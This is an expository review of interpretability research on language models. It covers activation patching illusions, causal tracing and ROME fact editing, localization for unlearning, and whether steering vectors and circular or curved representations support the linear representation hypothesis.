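| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, one direction patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

1. Neuron 3 does the real work. It copies the input, and the output depends on it.
2. Neuron 1 also copies the input, but nothing uses it. Neuron 2 could affect the output, but it is always zero.
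3. The experimenter patches the direction that mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. This sets their sum to 5, its value on the other input, and keeps the difference between them at 1.
4. The only values that fit are 3 and 2. Neuron 2 is now active, and it raises the output by 4.

The output is exactly what the network would produce for an input of 5. But the patch produced it by taking information from a neuron that nothing uses and sending it through one that is normally silent, while neuron 3 stayed the same. An experimenter who saw the matching output might wrongly conclude that this direction carries the input to the output. No input can produce the patched state, so it is also the kind of unnatural pattern that Jazayeri and Afraz warned about in the brain.

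Patching more of the activation exposes the problem. If the experimenter replaces neurons 1 and 2 completely, they become 5 and 0, and the output stays at 1. So a direction should be suspect if patching it has a large effect but patching the whole component that contains it has almost none. Makelov and colleagues reported such a direction in an MLP in the middle of GPT-2 small, on the John and Mary task. They found it with a method that adjusts a direction until patching it changes the output as desired, and nothing in that method prevents it from using silent pathways. They also gave an example they considered sound, a direction in the residual stream that matched earlier findings about the circuit.

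Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues disputed this in 2024 in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the method being criticized. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it too. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

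Their first argument is reasonable, because a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons, and later layers may ignore some of them. A direction that captures the information well could then include an unused part without being an artifact. But the argument doesn't justify the inference in the three-neuron case, where the patch succeeds and the obvious explanation is wrong. The disagreement is mainly about how often this happens in real networks and what to call it. To claim that the network normally uses a direction, a researcher still needs evidence beyond a successful patch.

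### Which conclusions need joint interventions

A patch at one site supports fairly modest claims, all of them limited to the chosen prompts and metric.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing this activation changes the output | One patch, in either direction |
| With everything else clean, the network needs this activation | One noising patch |
| With everything else corrupted, this activation restores the behaviour | One denoising patch |
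| This component plays no part in the behaviour | Patches in both directions, alone and together with components that might do the same job |
| Two components are redundant, or depend on each other | Each patched alone, then both together |
| These components account for the behaviour | Patches of everything outside the set, plus removal of the same parts from the set and from the whole network |

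Patching one site at a time can show that a component influences a behaviour, but it can't show whether the rest of the mechanism is local or distributed. If only one site has a clear effect, that component may produce the behaviour by itself, information from many components may pass through it, or the other components may be redundant and so have no effect when patched alone. If no site has a clear effect, the mechanism may need several parts at once.

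Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from already identified components so that they don't have to search every combination. They ablate each remaining head twice, once with those components working and once without them, and look for heads whose effect is larger in the second case. In GPT-2 small this takes fewer than 300 runs per prompt.

They tried it on the three name movers. Ablating these together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. Their method ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. When they started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only about 40%, so the result was specific to the name movers. Adding the eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit cut its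 incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

The results beyond this circuit were weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of the 12 tests on other groups of heads, but the average correlation was just 0.12. The method also depends on the starting set, so it is of little use if a researcher begins with the wrong components or with a mechanism that has no dominant part.

Experimenters can instead score whole sets from the start. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects heads by removing and restoring them jointly, in both patching directions, so interactions within the set count toward its score. The resulting trade-off between removal and recovery differed from the one produced by ranking heads one at a time. The paper notes that the comparison changed both the scoring and the search procedure, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of either.

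Even joint interventions may reveal some relationships more easily than others. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a network of 24 components with known roles and had a learning system predict the effects of interventions without telling it those roles. Testing 56 pairs instead of 4 cut the system's error on untested interventions by more than half. The system reliably identified redundant components, but not pairs that together did something neither could do alone.

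## Did locating facts inside language models explain how they are stored?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used activation patching to locate such facts, then changed the weights there to insert false ones. The edits worked, which they took as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. Eleven months later, another team found that knowing where activation patching located an individual fact was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

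### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues called their method causal tracing. It is a form of denoising and takes three runs:

1. The network reads the prompt and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the activations.
2. The network reads the prompt again, but the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run, restores one saved activation, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

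Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the network's answer is computed there, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the residual stream after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, while restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

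Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs detect the subject and add the network's stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. This explanation localizes recall to one kind of component, a range of layers and a single token. But it still spreads recall over several layers, and they conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact.

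The tracing results are also less precise than they look. When researchers trace MLPs, they usually restore a window of neighbouring layers, often five or ten, and wider windows produce larger effects. A peak at layer 15 therefore doesn't mean that restoring layer 15 alone could recover the answer.

### Rewriting a fact with ROME

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a lookup table. The first matrix helps produce a key k that identifies the subject, and W turns the key into a value Wk, which holds information about the subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

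1. Find the key by averaging the MLP's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over about 50 short random contexts.
2. Search for a value v that makes the network answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, while changing the network's general description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that this key retrieves the new value:

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where uᵀk = 1

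The new matrix maps k exactly to v. It also changes the output for any other key j by (v − Wk)uᵀj, so ROME sets u to keep this change small for keys that occur in ordinary text.

When 7,500 false facts were edited into GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before any edit. When ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer was used instead, the true answer was more probable for these subjects 40.4% of the time.

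Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits generalized best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, so on average the best places to edit matched the locations that causal tracing had identified.

### The test on individual facts

Averages can match even if the tracing map is no help with any particular fact. If a network stores some facts in layer 5 and others in layer 17, edits should work best when they follow each fact's own map. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 28-layer model, completed correctly. For many of them, tracing peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit.

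Both quantities are fractions. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that restoring a layer recovers. In one of the paper's examples, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer had raised it to 40%, the effect would have been (40 − 0.1) / (92.3 − 0.1) = 0.43. The rewrite score is the rise in the false answer's probability after an edit, as a share of the largest possible rise. An edit that raised it from 2% to 95% would score 93 / 98 = 0.95.

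Hase and colleagues edited the facts at nine layers. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 should have been easier to rewrite there. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at that layer, and close to zero at most others.

They then measured how much of the variation in editing success they could predict from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both.

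| Edit | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, scored on the original prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| ROME, scored on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| ROME, erasing the true answer | 85.7% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning five layers to give the true answer despite noise | 63.4% | 10.0% | 66.6% |

The paraphrase row is stronger evidence against tracing than the first row. In the first row, ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the last layer's failures. In the paraphrase row, the choice of layer left more than 70% of the variation unexplained, and tracing added only 2.4 points.

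The task in the last row imitates causal tracing as closely as an edit can, because the network receives the same noisy subject and has to produce the same true answer. Even there, tracing added only 3.2 points, the most for any of the five editing tasks and four editing methods tested. The result also held when the analysis was limited to the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

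Later work suggests that the best layer to edit depends more on the model than on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best editing layer. Average tracing maps can still help find that layer. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across the layers of LLaDA. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than the map suggested. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger average tracing effects. These results are consistent with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing added little once they knew the layer.

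### Why could edits succeed in the wrong place?

Perhaps causal tracing finds where information passes, as denoising did in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, and not where the network stores it.

An edit may also be able to override a fact from many places. Information builds up in the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer may outweigh what the other layers contribute. ROME searches for a value that produces the new answer, and the search doesn't require the old answer to have come from the layer being edited. Makelov and colleagues connect such edits to the silent pathways they found with patching.

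Hase and colleagues conclude more generally that tracing and editing are suited to different questions. Researchers use tracing to find where an activation carries the fact during a run, and editing to find where a change to the weights would best alter the answer.

Maps of single facts may also be unreliable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. This is only a handful of examples, but a map that shifts by eight layers when the prompt is reworded could predict little about a fact.

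The 2023 data directly support the idea that ROME overrides stored facts, since its edits succeeded at nearly every layer. The data can't show whether causal tracing had found the stored facts, because nobody knew where GPT-J stored them.

### Planting facts in known weights

Researchers have since removed that uncertainty by choosing where a model learns a fact. Most of these experiments are about unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove certain information while keeping the rest.

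In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught two models facts about fictitious authors while allowing only a random 10% of the vectors in their MLPs to change. They then tried to remove the facts by updating either those same vectors or a different random 10%. Across four unlearning methods and five random seeds, updating the same vectors had no reliable advantage in forgetting the target facts while retaining others (every p-value was above 0.3). In a separate test without planted facts, updating regions chosen by three existing localization methods worked less well than updating random ones.

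In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 36 planted targets and found, as in GPT-J, that one fixed choice of which weights to update worked better than choosing by where each fact was stored. Their localization score identified the weights that held each fact almost perfectly, at 0.981 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the weights that held the fact were the better ones to update for only 17 of the 36 targets. Always updating LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning, would have been the better choice for 35.

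Location may matter more for whether the information stays gone. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal details of invented people in chosen weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In the smaller model, the strongest existing unlearning method, SimNPO, suppressed email addresses well, but its changes hardly favoured the chosen weights, scoring 0.515 on the same scale. A simple method restricted to those weights scored 0.915. When the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, the restricted method leaked the fewest supposedly forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well at keeping phone and driver's licence numbers from leaking. The two methods used different training objectives, so the advantage for email addresses may not come entirely from location.

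Knowing where a fact is stored is also different from having a localized explanation. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's weights at random through most of the network. The models could memorise the details in an arbitrary 5% of those weights, but not usably in 1% or 2%. This fits the conjecture that a network could store a fact in many different places, although ordinary training doesn't restrict storage in this way.

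### Targeting the lookup step

The strongest reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing was the wrong way to locate facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) divide recall into two stages. The first is fact lookup, in which fairly early MLPs add attributes such as an athlete's sport to the representation of the athlete's name. The second is extraction, in which later heads and MLPs turn that attribute into an answer. They argue that methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out the extraction components, so editing those components may leave the fact intact and retrievable with another prompt.

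To find the layers that look up an athlete's sport, they trained probes to read the sport and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, roughly layers 2 to 8 in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Probing this way needs a small set of possible answers, so for more varied facts they used path patching, which changes the signal from one component to another without changing the other routes. They first found the components that wrote the answer to the output, then the MLPs that fed into those components.

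The table shows models' accuracy after they were trained to forget which athletes play basketball. In the multiple-choice test, which offered four sports, lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Weights they updated | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 |
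| All MLPs | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 |
| Whole network | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 |

Updating the parts of the model chosen by attribution patching seemed to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still chose the right sport 77% of the time when the question changed form. Causal tracing did even worse. Targeting the parts that look up facts worked best, but it beat updating the whole network by much less than it beat either tracing method.

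Guo and colleagues also edited models to give false sports for selected athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half of those athletes. This recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information about the other half when causal tracing had chosen the weights to edit, compared with about 20% when fact lookup had. But editing the whole network or random components was competitive with fact lookup on this test. Before any retraining, probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited with the tracing methods. This is good evidence that tracing often selected places the information passes through.

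*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) found that existing unlearning methods barely changed the individual vectors in the weights that encoded a concept, and mostly suppressed their use. Ablating those vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks.

A better account of the mechanism can therefore help, at least when the aim is to remove information however a question is worded. But the account Guo and colleagues used was coarse. For one set of 16 facts, the lookup MLPs contained 1.13 billion weights. The account helped because it identified the right step in the computation, which was spread over several layers.

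### What researchers took from the first map

This history gives the selection claim mixed support. Meng and colleagues were building on a 2021 proposal that MLPs work as key-value memories, so the idea that MLPs hold facts did not come from causal tracing. Convenience more clearly influenced what counted as knowledge. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) attributes the focus on simple facts to their tractability, since they have a clear subject, relation and answer, and there are established ways to score an edit. These advantages would favour simple facts whatever tool researchers used to locate them.

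Causal tracing can show effects spread across many layers. Hase and colleagues used it to show that the effects for many facts peaked outside the layers usually edited. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to argue against a single location for rules. In GPT-J, the effects for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4, and those for specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15. The false precision came mostly from researchers averaging over many facts, choosing the peak, and assuming that a place that could restore the answer also stored it.

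Convenient tools made the first claim easy to check as well as to make, and the challenge to it came quickly, without any new kind of tool. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing, ROME and the dataset that Meng and colleagues had built, and added a comparison across individual facts. Guo and colleagues used probes and a more selective form of patching.

Inheritance has the best support, although the evidence is a set of examples and nobody has counted how common they are. *Moir* (2026) still chooses its editing layers by causal tracing and treats a peak as a sign of highly localized storage. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements at a software library's default layer, without checking whether a layer chosen for facts suits moral judgements. Keeping a default can be sensible, since a fixed layer often works well. Critics of localization have also kept the original focus on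 MLPs. Lee and colleagues restricted their experiments to MLPs because earlier work had identified them as the main store of knowledge. Guo and colleagues found attention heads that affected how the models represented an athlete's sport, but left them out of the lookup mechanism, citing earlier findings that MLPs perform most of the lookup.

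## Does successful steering show that a concept is a single direction?

ROME could insert a false fact at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so a successful edit did not show where the model had stored the true one. Similarly, successful steering does not show what form a concept takes. If adding one vector makes a model flatter its users, the model may represent flattery as that vector, which would be a very simple localized explanation, but the steering result alone does not establish this.

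### How to build a steering vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common method for building steering vectors. They took multiple-choice questions in which one answer, (A) or (B), shows a behaviour and the other does not. For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the answer's token twice, once with each answer filled in. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. They added it to the activation at the last token of new questions, always at the same layer, and varied the strength α. They chose the layer by testing every layer on separate questions, and used layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat. They also shuffled which letter stood for the behaviour, because otherwise the vector might only have made the model answer "A".

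### A vector that works on a curved concept

Suppose a network stores how warm a day is in two numbers. Cold, mild and hot days lie on a half-circle, at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Later layers use the first number as the score for "hot", its negative as the score for "cold", and the second number as the score for "mild". An experimenter who subtracts the cold point from the hot point gets the steering vector (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0).

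| Day | Strength α | Activation | "Cold" | "Mild" | "Hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cold | 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cold | 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mild | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild | 1 | (2, 1) | −2 | 1 | 2 |

At full strength the vector turns a cold day into a hot one exactly, and it makes the network classify a mild day as hot too. "Mild" depends on the second number, which this vector cannot change, but someone who checked only these results might conclude that warmth is the first number. At half strength the cold day should become mild, but it lands at (0, 0), where no real day lies and the network scores the three answers equally. The steered mild day also lies off the curve, so it is an unnatural state of the kind that Jazayeri and Afraz warned about in the brain.

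### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The usual justification for steering along a straight line is the linear representation hypothesis. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide it into two claims: every representation in a large language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the model's internal state is a simple sum of a few of these representations at a time. In symbols, an activation h is

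h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a fixed direction that stands for one concept, and each f measures how strongly that concept is present. For any input, nearly all the f's are zero. A model may have far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, in which case the directions can't all be exactly at right angles to each other, only nearly so.

A steering result can seem to support three claims of increasing strength:

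- Adding the direction changes the behaviour.
- The network uses the direction when nobody intervenes.
- The concept is nothing more than that direction.

Steering tests only whether adding the direction changes the behaviour. In the patching example with silent neurons, a direction changed the output even though the network never used it. In the warmth example, the network does use the direction, but the concept also has another dimension. To show that a network uses a direction, a researcher needs evidence that ordinary inputs move the activation along it and that blocking this movement changes the output. To show that the concept is nothing more than the direction, the researcher must also examine more than two values of the concept and check that nothing outside the direction matters.

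### How reliably does steering change behaviour?

Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets and two chat models, at seven strengths (α) from −1.5 to 1.5. They measured the logit difference in favour of the answer that shows the behaviour, and fitted a straight line to it against α. A positive slope means the vector moved the model toward the behaviour, and a negative slope means it moved the model away. Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and in several datasets almost half the questions did. An average can hide this, because if 60 questions out of 100 move by +2 and the other 40 by −1, the average effect is still +0.8.

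Some of the variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. In some datasets the models were easier to steer towards (A) and in others towards (B), even though the two letters were equally common in the data the researchers used to build the vector. Most vectors still worked when a new instruction told the model to show more or less of the behaviour, but on average they worked less well.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later found the same problem with vectors built from several kinds of prompt. It used 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Every kind of prompt produced a positive average effect, but between 29% and 43% of the test examples moved in the opposite direction. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the examples did.

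*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for the cause of unreliable steering in 36 datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way, and when the vector cleanly separated activations with the behaviour from those without it. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. But Tan and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as poor questions or a dataset that mixes several behaviours. A mixture of two behaviours, each with its own straight direction, would also make the differences for individual questions point in different directions, so unreliable steering is only weak evidence that the representation is curved.

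Another of Braun's results more directly challenges the identification of a concept with its steering vector. For the same behaviour, seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed on the same datasets. The vectors may share a component that produces the steering effect, but we can't identify that component from the success of one vector.

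### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

A user can also get a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge by asking it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while including a given concept. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

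Some of the steering vectors came from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each feature by the text that activates it, and can steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations or by holding the feature's strength at a chosen value.

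The table shows average steering scores and how well each method detected a concept in a text. For detection, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, published labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
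| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe and the difference between averages detected concepts equally well, but the probe's direction was much worse for steering. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one for steering it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) uses an existing term for this mismatch, the "predict/control discrepancy".

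ReFT-r1 also uses one direction per concept, but it scored more than twice as high as the difference-between-averages method. How researchers find the direction evidently matters a great deal, so the low steering scores do not show that a single direction is inadequate.

The same may be true of sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the published labels were at fault. They labelled features themselves by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. On several of the site's forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in the AxBench results, though less well than prompting. The topics may have been easier than AxBench's, since prompting also scored higher on them. Their method also checked each feature's effect on the output, but dropping this check made little difference. For these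 features, at least, a direction that detected a topic could usually steer towards it as well.

Steering a model towards a topic may not require using the model's own representation of it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, including coffee, chess and snow. The logit lens, which interprets activations using the vectors that the network uses to score words, generally worked best. A vector that raises the score of "coffee" can make a model write about coffee even if earlier layers represent coffee in some other way.

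People can also steer successfully without understanding the problem they are fixing. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) asked eight machine-learning practitioners to correct two kinds of error in CLIP, a model that links images with text, by adjusting sparse autoencoder features. All eight corrected both, sometimes without identifying the cause or the responsible feature. Six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether an explanation sounded plausible. This was a small interview study, but it suggests people may readily take a successful intervention as support for an explanation.

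### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that need more than one dimension. If a concept lies on a circle, a sparse autoencoder should learn many similar directions around it. So they grouped features with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months.

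Two one-dimensional features can together occupy a plane. Latitude and longitude, for example, can vary independently, so each could have its own direction. The coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other. If the radius is 1 and one coordinate is 0.6, the other must be 0.8 or −0.8. Engels and colleagues count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. They still accept that activations are sums of features, and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They found few other interpretable examples among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, and could not say whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

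To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of the 49 correctly.

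The intervention shows that the circle carries information about the day, but not that the model calculates by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a different procedure in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The opposite patch made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". The sum appears at layer 18, but probes could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

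The addition uses other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers and so suit decimal arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 MLP. A representation can therefore be curved even when a small set of components does the computation, so evidence against a single direction is not necessarily evidence for a distributed mechanism.

### Codes based on size and a curve for counting

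Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, are a clearer exception to the linear hypothesis. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations*, Róbert Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat a list of tokens. The smallest networks marked each token's position by the size of its contribution to the memory, not by its direction. This is like storing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 3 + 0.7 + 0.02, which puts all three on one line, so reading the last digit requires subtracting the larger ones. The researchers confirmed the code by learning the scale for each position and using it to swap tokens in the memory. The result disproves the claim that networks only ever learn directions, but because larger networks used linear codes for the same task, it provides little evidence about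 how often large language models use non-linear ones.

Anthropic researchers found a curve in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) studied how the model decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains, although its input consists of tokens. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in this count. Someone could have concluded from that result alone that the count was a single direction.

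Gurnee and colleagues instead averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. A probe can still predict the count because the curve advances along one direction while it bends in others. The bends help the model tell nearby counts apart, which would be hard on a single line. The mechanism that produces this curve is distributed across many attention heads, because no head alone produces enough variation.

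Two interventions confirmed that the model uses this region of activation space. In the first, the researchers removed the region, which substantially damaged the model's predictions only when the next token should have been a line break. In the second, they took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and replaced the average activation for the original count with the average for another count. This changed whether the model started a new line, even when they replaced only the six-dimensional part.

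### Steering along a curve

Researchers can also steer along a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

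Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's preferred answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours, and midway it sometimes went to unrelated words. The researchers also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's outputs without intervention. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. Across the four tasks, it was lower along the curve by a factor of 2.8 on average. Both paths end at the same activation, so testing only the final answer would have shown no difference.

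*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar advantage for curved steering when a model predicts numbers from a distribution. *MetaSteer* (2026), which introduces a non-linear steering method, found that some concepts behave more linearly than others, so the advantage probably depends on the concept.

But a smooth curve is also an assumption, because any seven points can be joined into a ring and the model may not use the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays in the same Llama model. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days.

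Gupta and colleagues also looked for meaning in the gaps between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" lies slightly towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" slightly towards Wednesday, which suggested that the ring tracks time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this shift, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation up to halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by at most about a minute. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed the prediction to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign of the push.

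Sentences evenly split between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. Their activations stayed near the line from the ring's centre to one of the two days, but moved inwards by 21% to 27%. Each day therefore behaves somewhat like a separate direction, with the activation's distance along it reflecting confidence. This is closer to the linear hypothesis than a continuous ring would be, except that seven directions in one plane cannot all be nearly at right angles to each other.

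Gupta and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to colour or other continuous concepts, because weekdays come in seven discrete values. Part of the step-like pattern came from the scores of the weekday names themselves.

### Do linear methods hide curves?

The linear counting probe could hide a curve because its near-perfect score gave researchers no reason to look further. But linear methods have also helped researchers find curves. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping features that are each a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress when they first tried patching and probing without such features, partly because they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They then found the character count using a related method that also breaks activations into features.

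Even the swap that confirmed the counting curve used ordinary differences between averages, with a different vector for each pair of counts. Averaging at 150 values instead of two revealed the curve. Gurnee and colleagues say that this kind of geometric analysis takes researchers a lot of time.

Many behaviours respond to a single direction, and Braun cites work on truthfulness, sentiment and refusal. A vector that works on most inputs may be enough for someone who only wants to increase or decrease a behaviour. But behaviours like flattery have no natural scale with many values, so researchers usually compare their presence with their absence. If the intermediate degrees lie on a curve, that comparison will miss the curve.

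## Do the tools, or other causes, decide which hypotheses are tested?

Researchers can be misled by a patching or steering result whether they test a wide or narrow range of hypotheses, so these errors don't show whether convenient tools influence which hypotheses they choose. To learn that, we need to know which hypotheses researchers considered, which they started testing and which they abandoned. There is little evidence of this kind.

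### Has anyone counted?

There appears to be no published count of how often interpretability papers test localized and distributed explanations. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, collected some of the necessary data. For each paper they reviewed, they recorded the technique, network design, model size and whether the code was public, but not the kind of explanation tested. They excluded black-box studies, which change a model's inputs without looking inside it, so their sample can't show what behavioural researchers were testing. Because they gave priority to work from 2025 and 2026, the sample also provides little evidence about the years before the tools became convenient.

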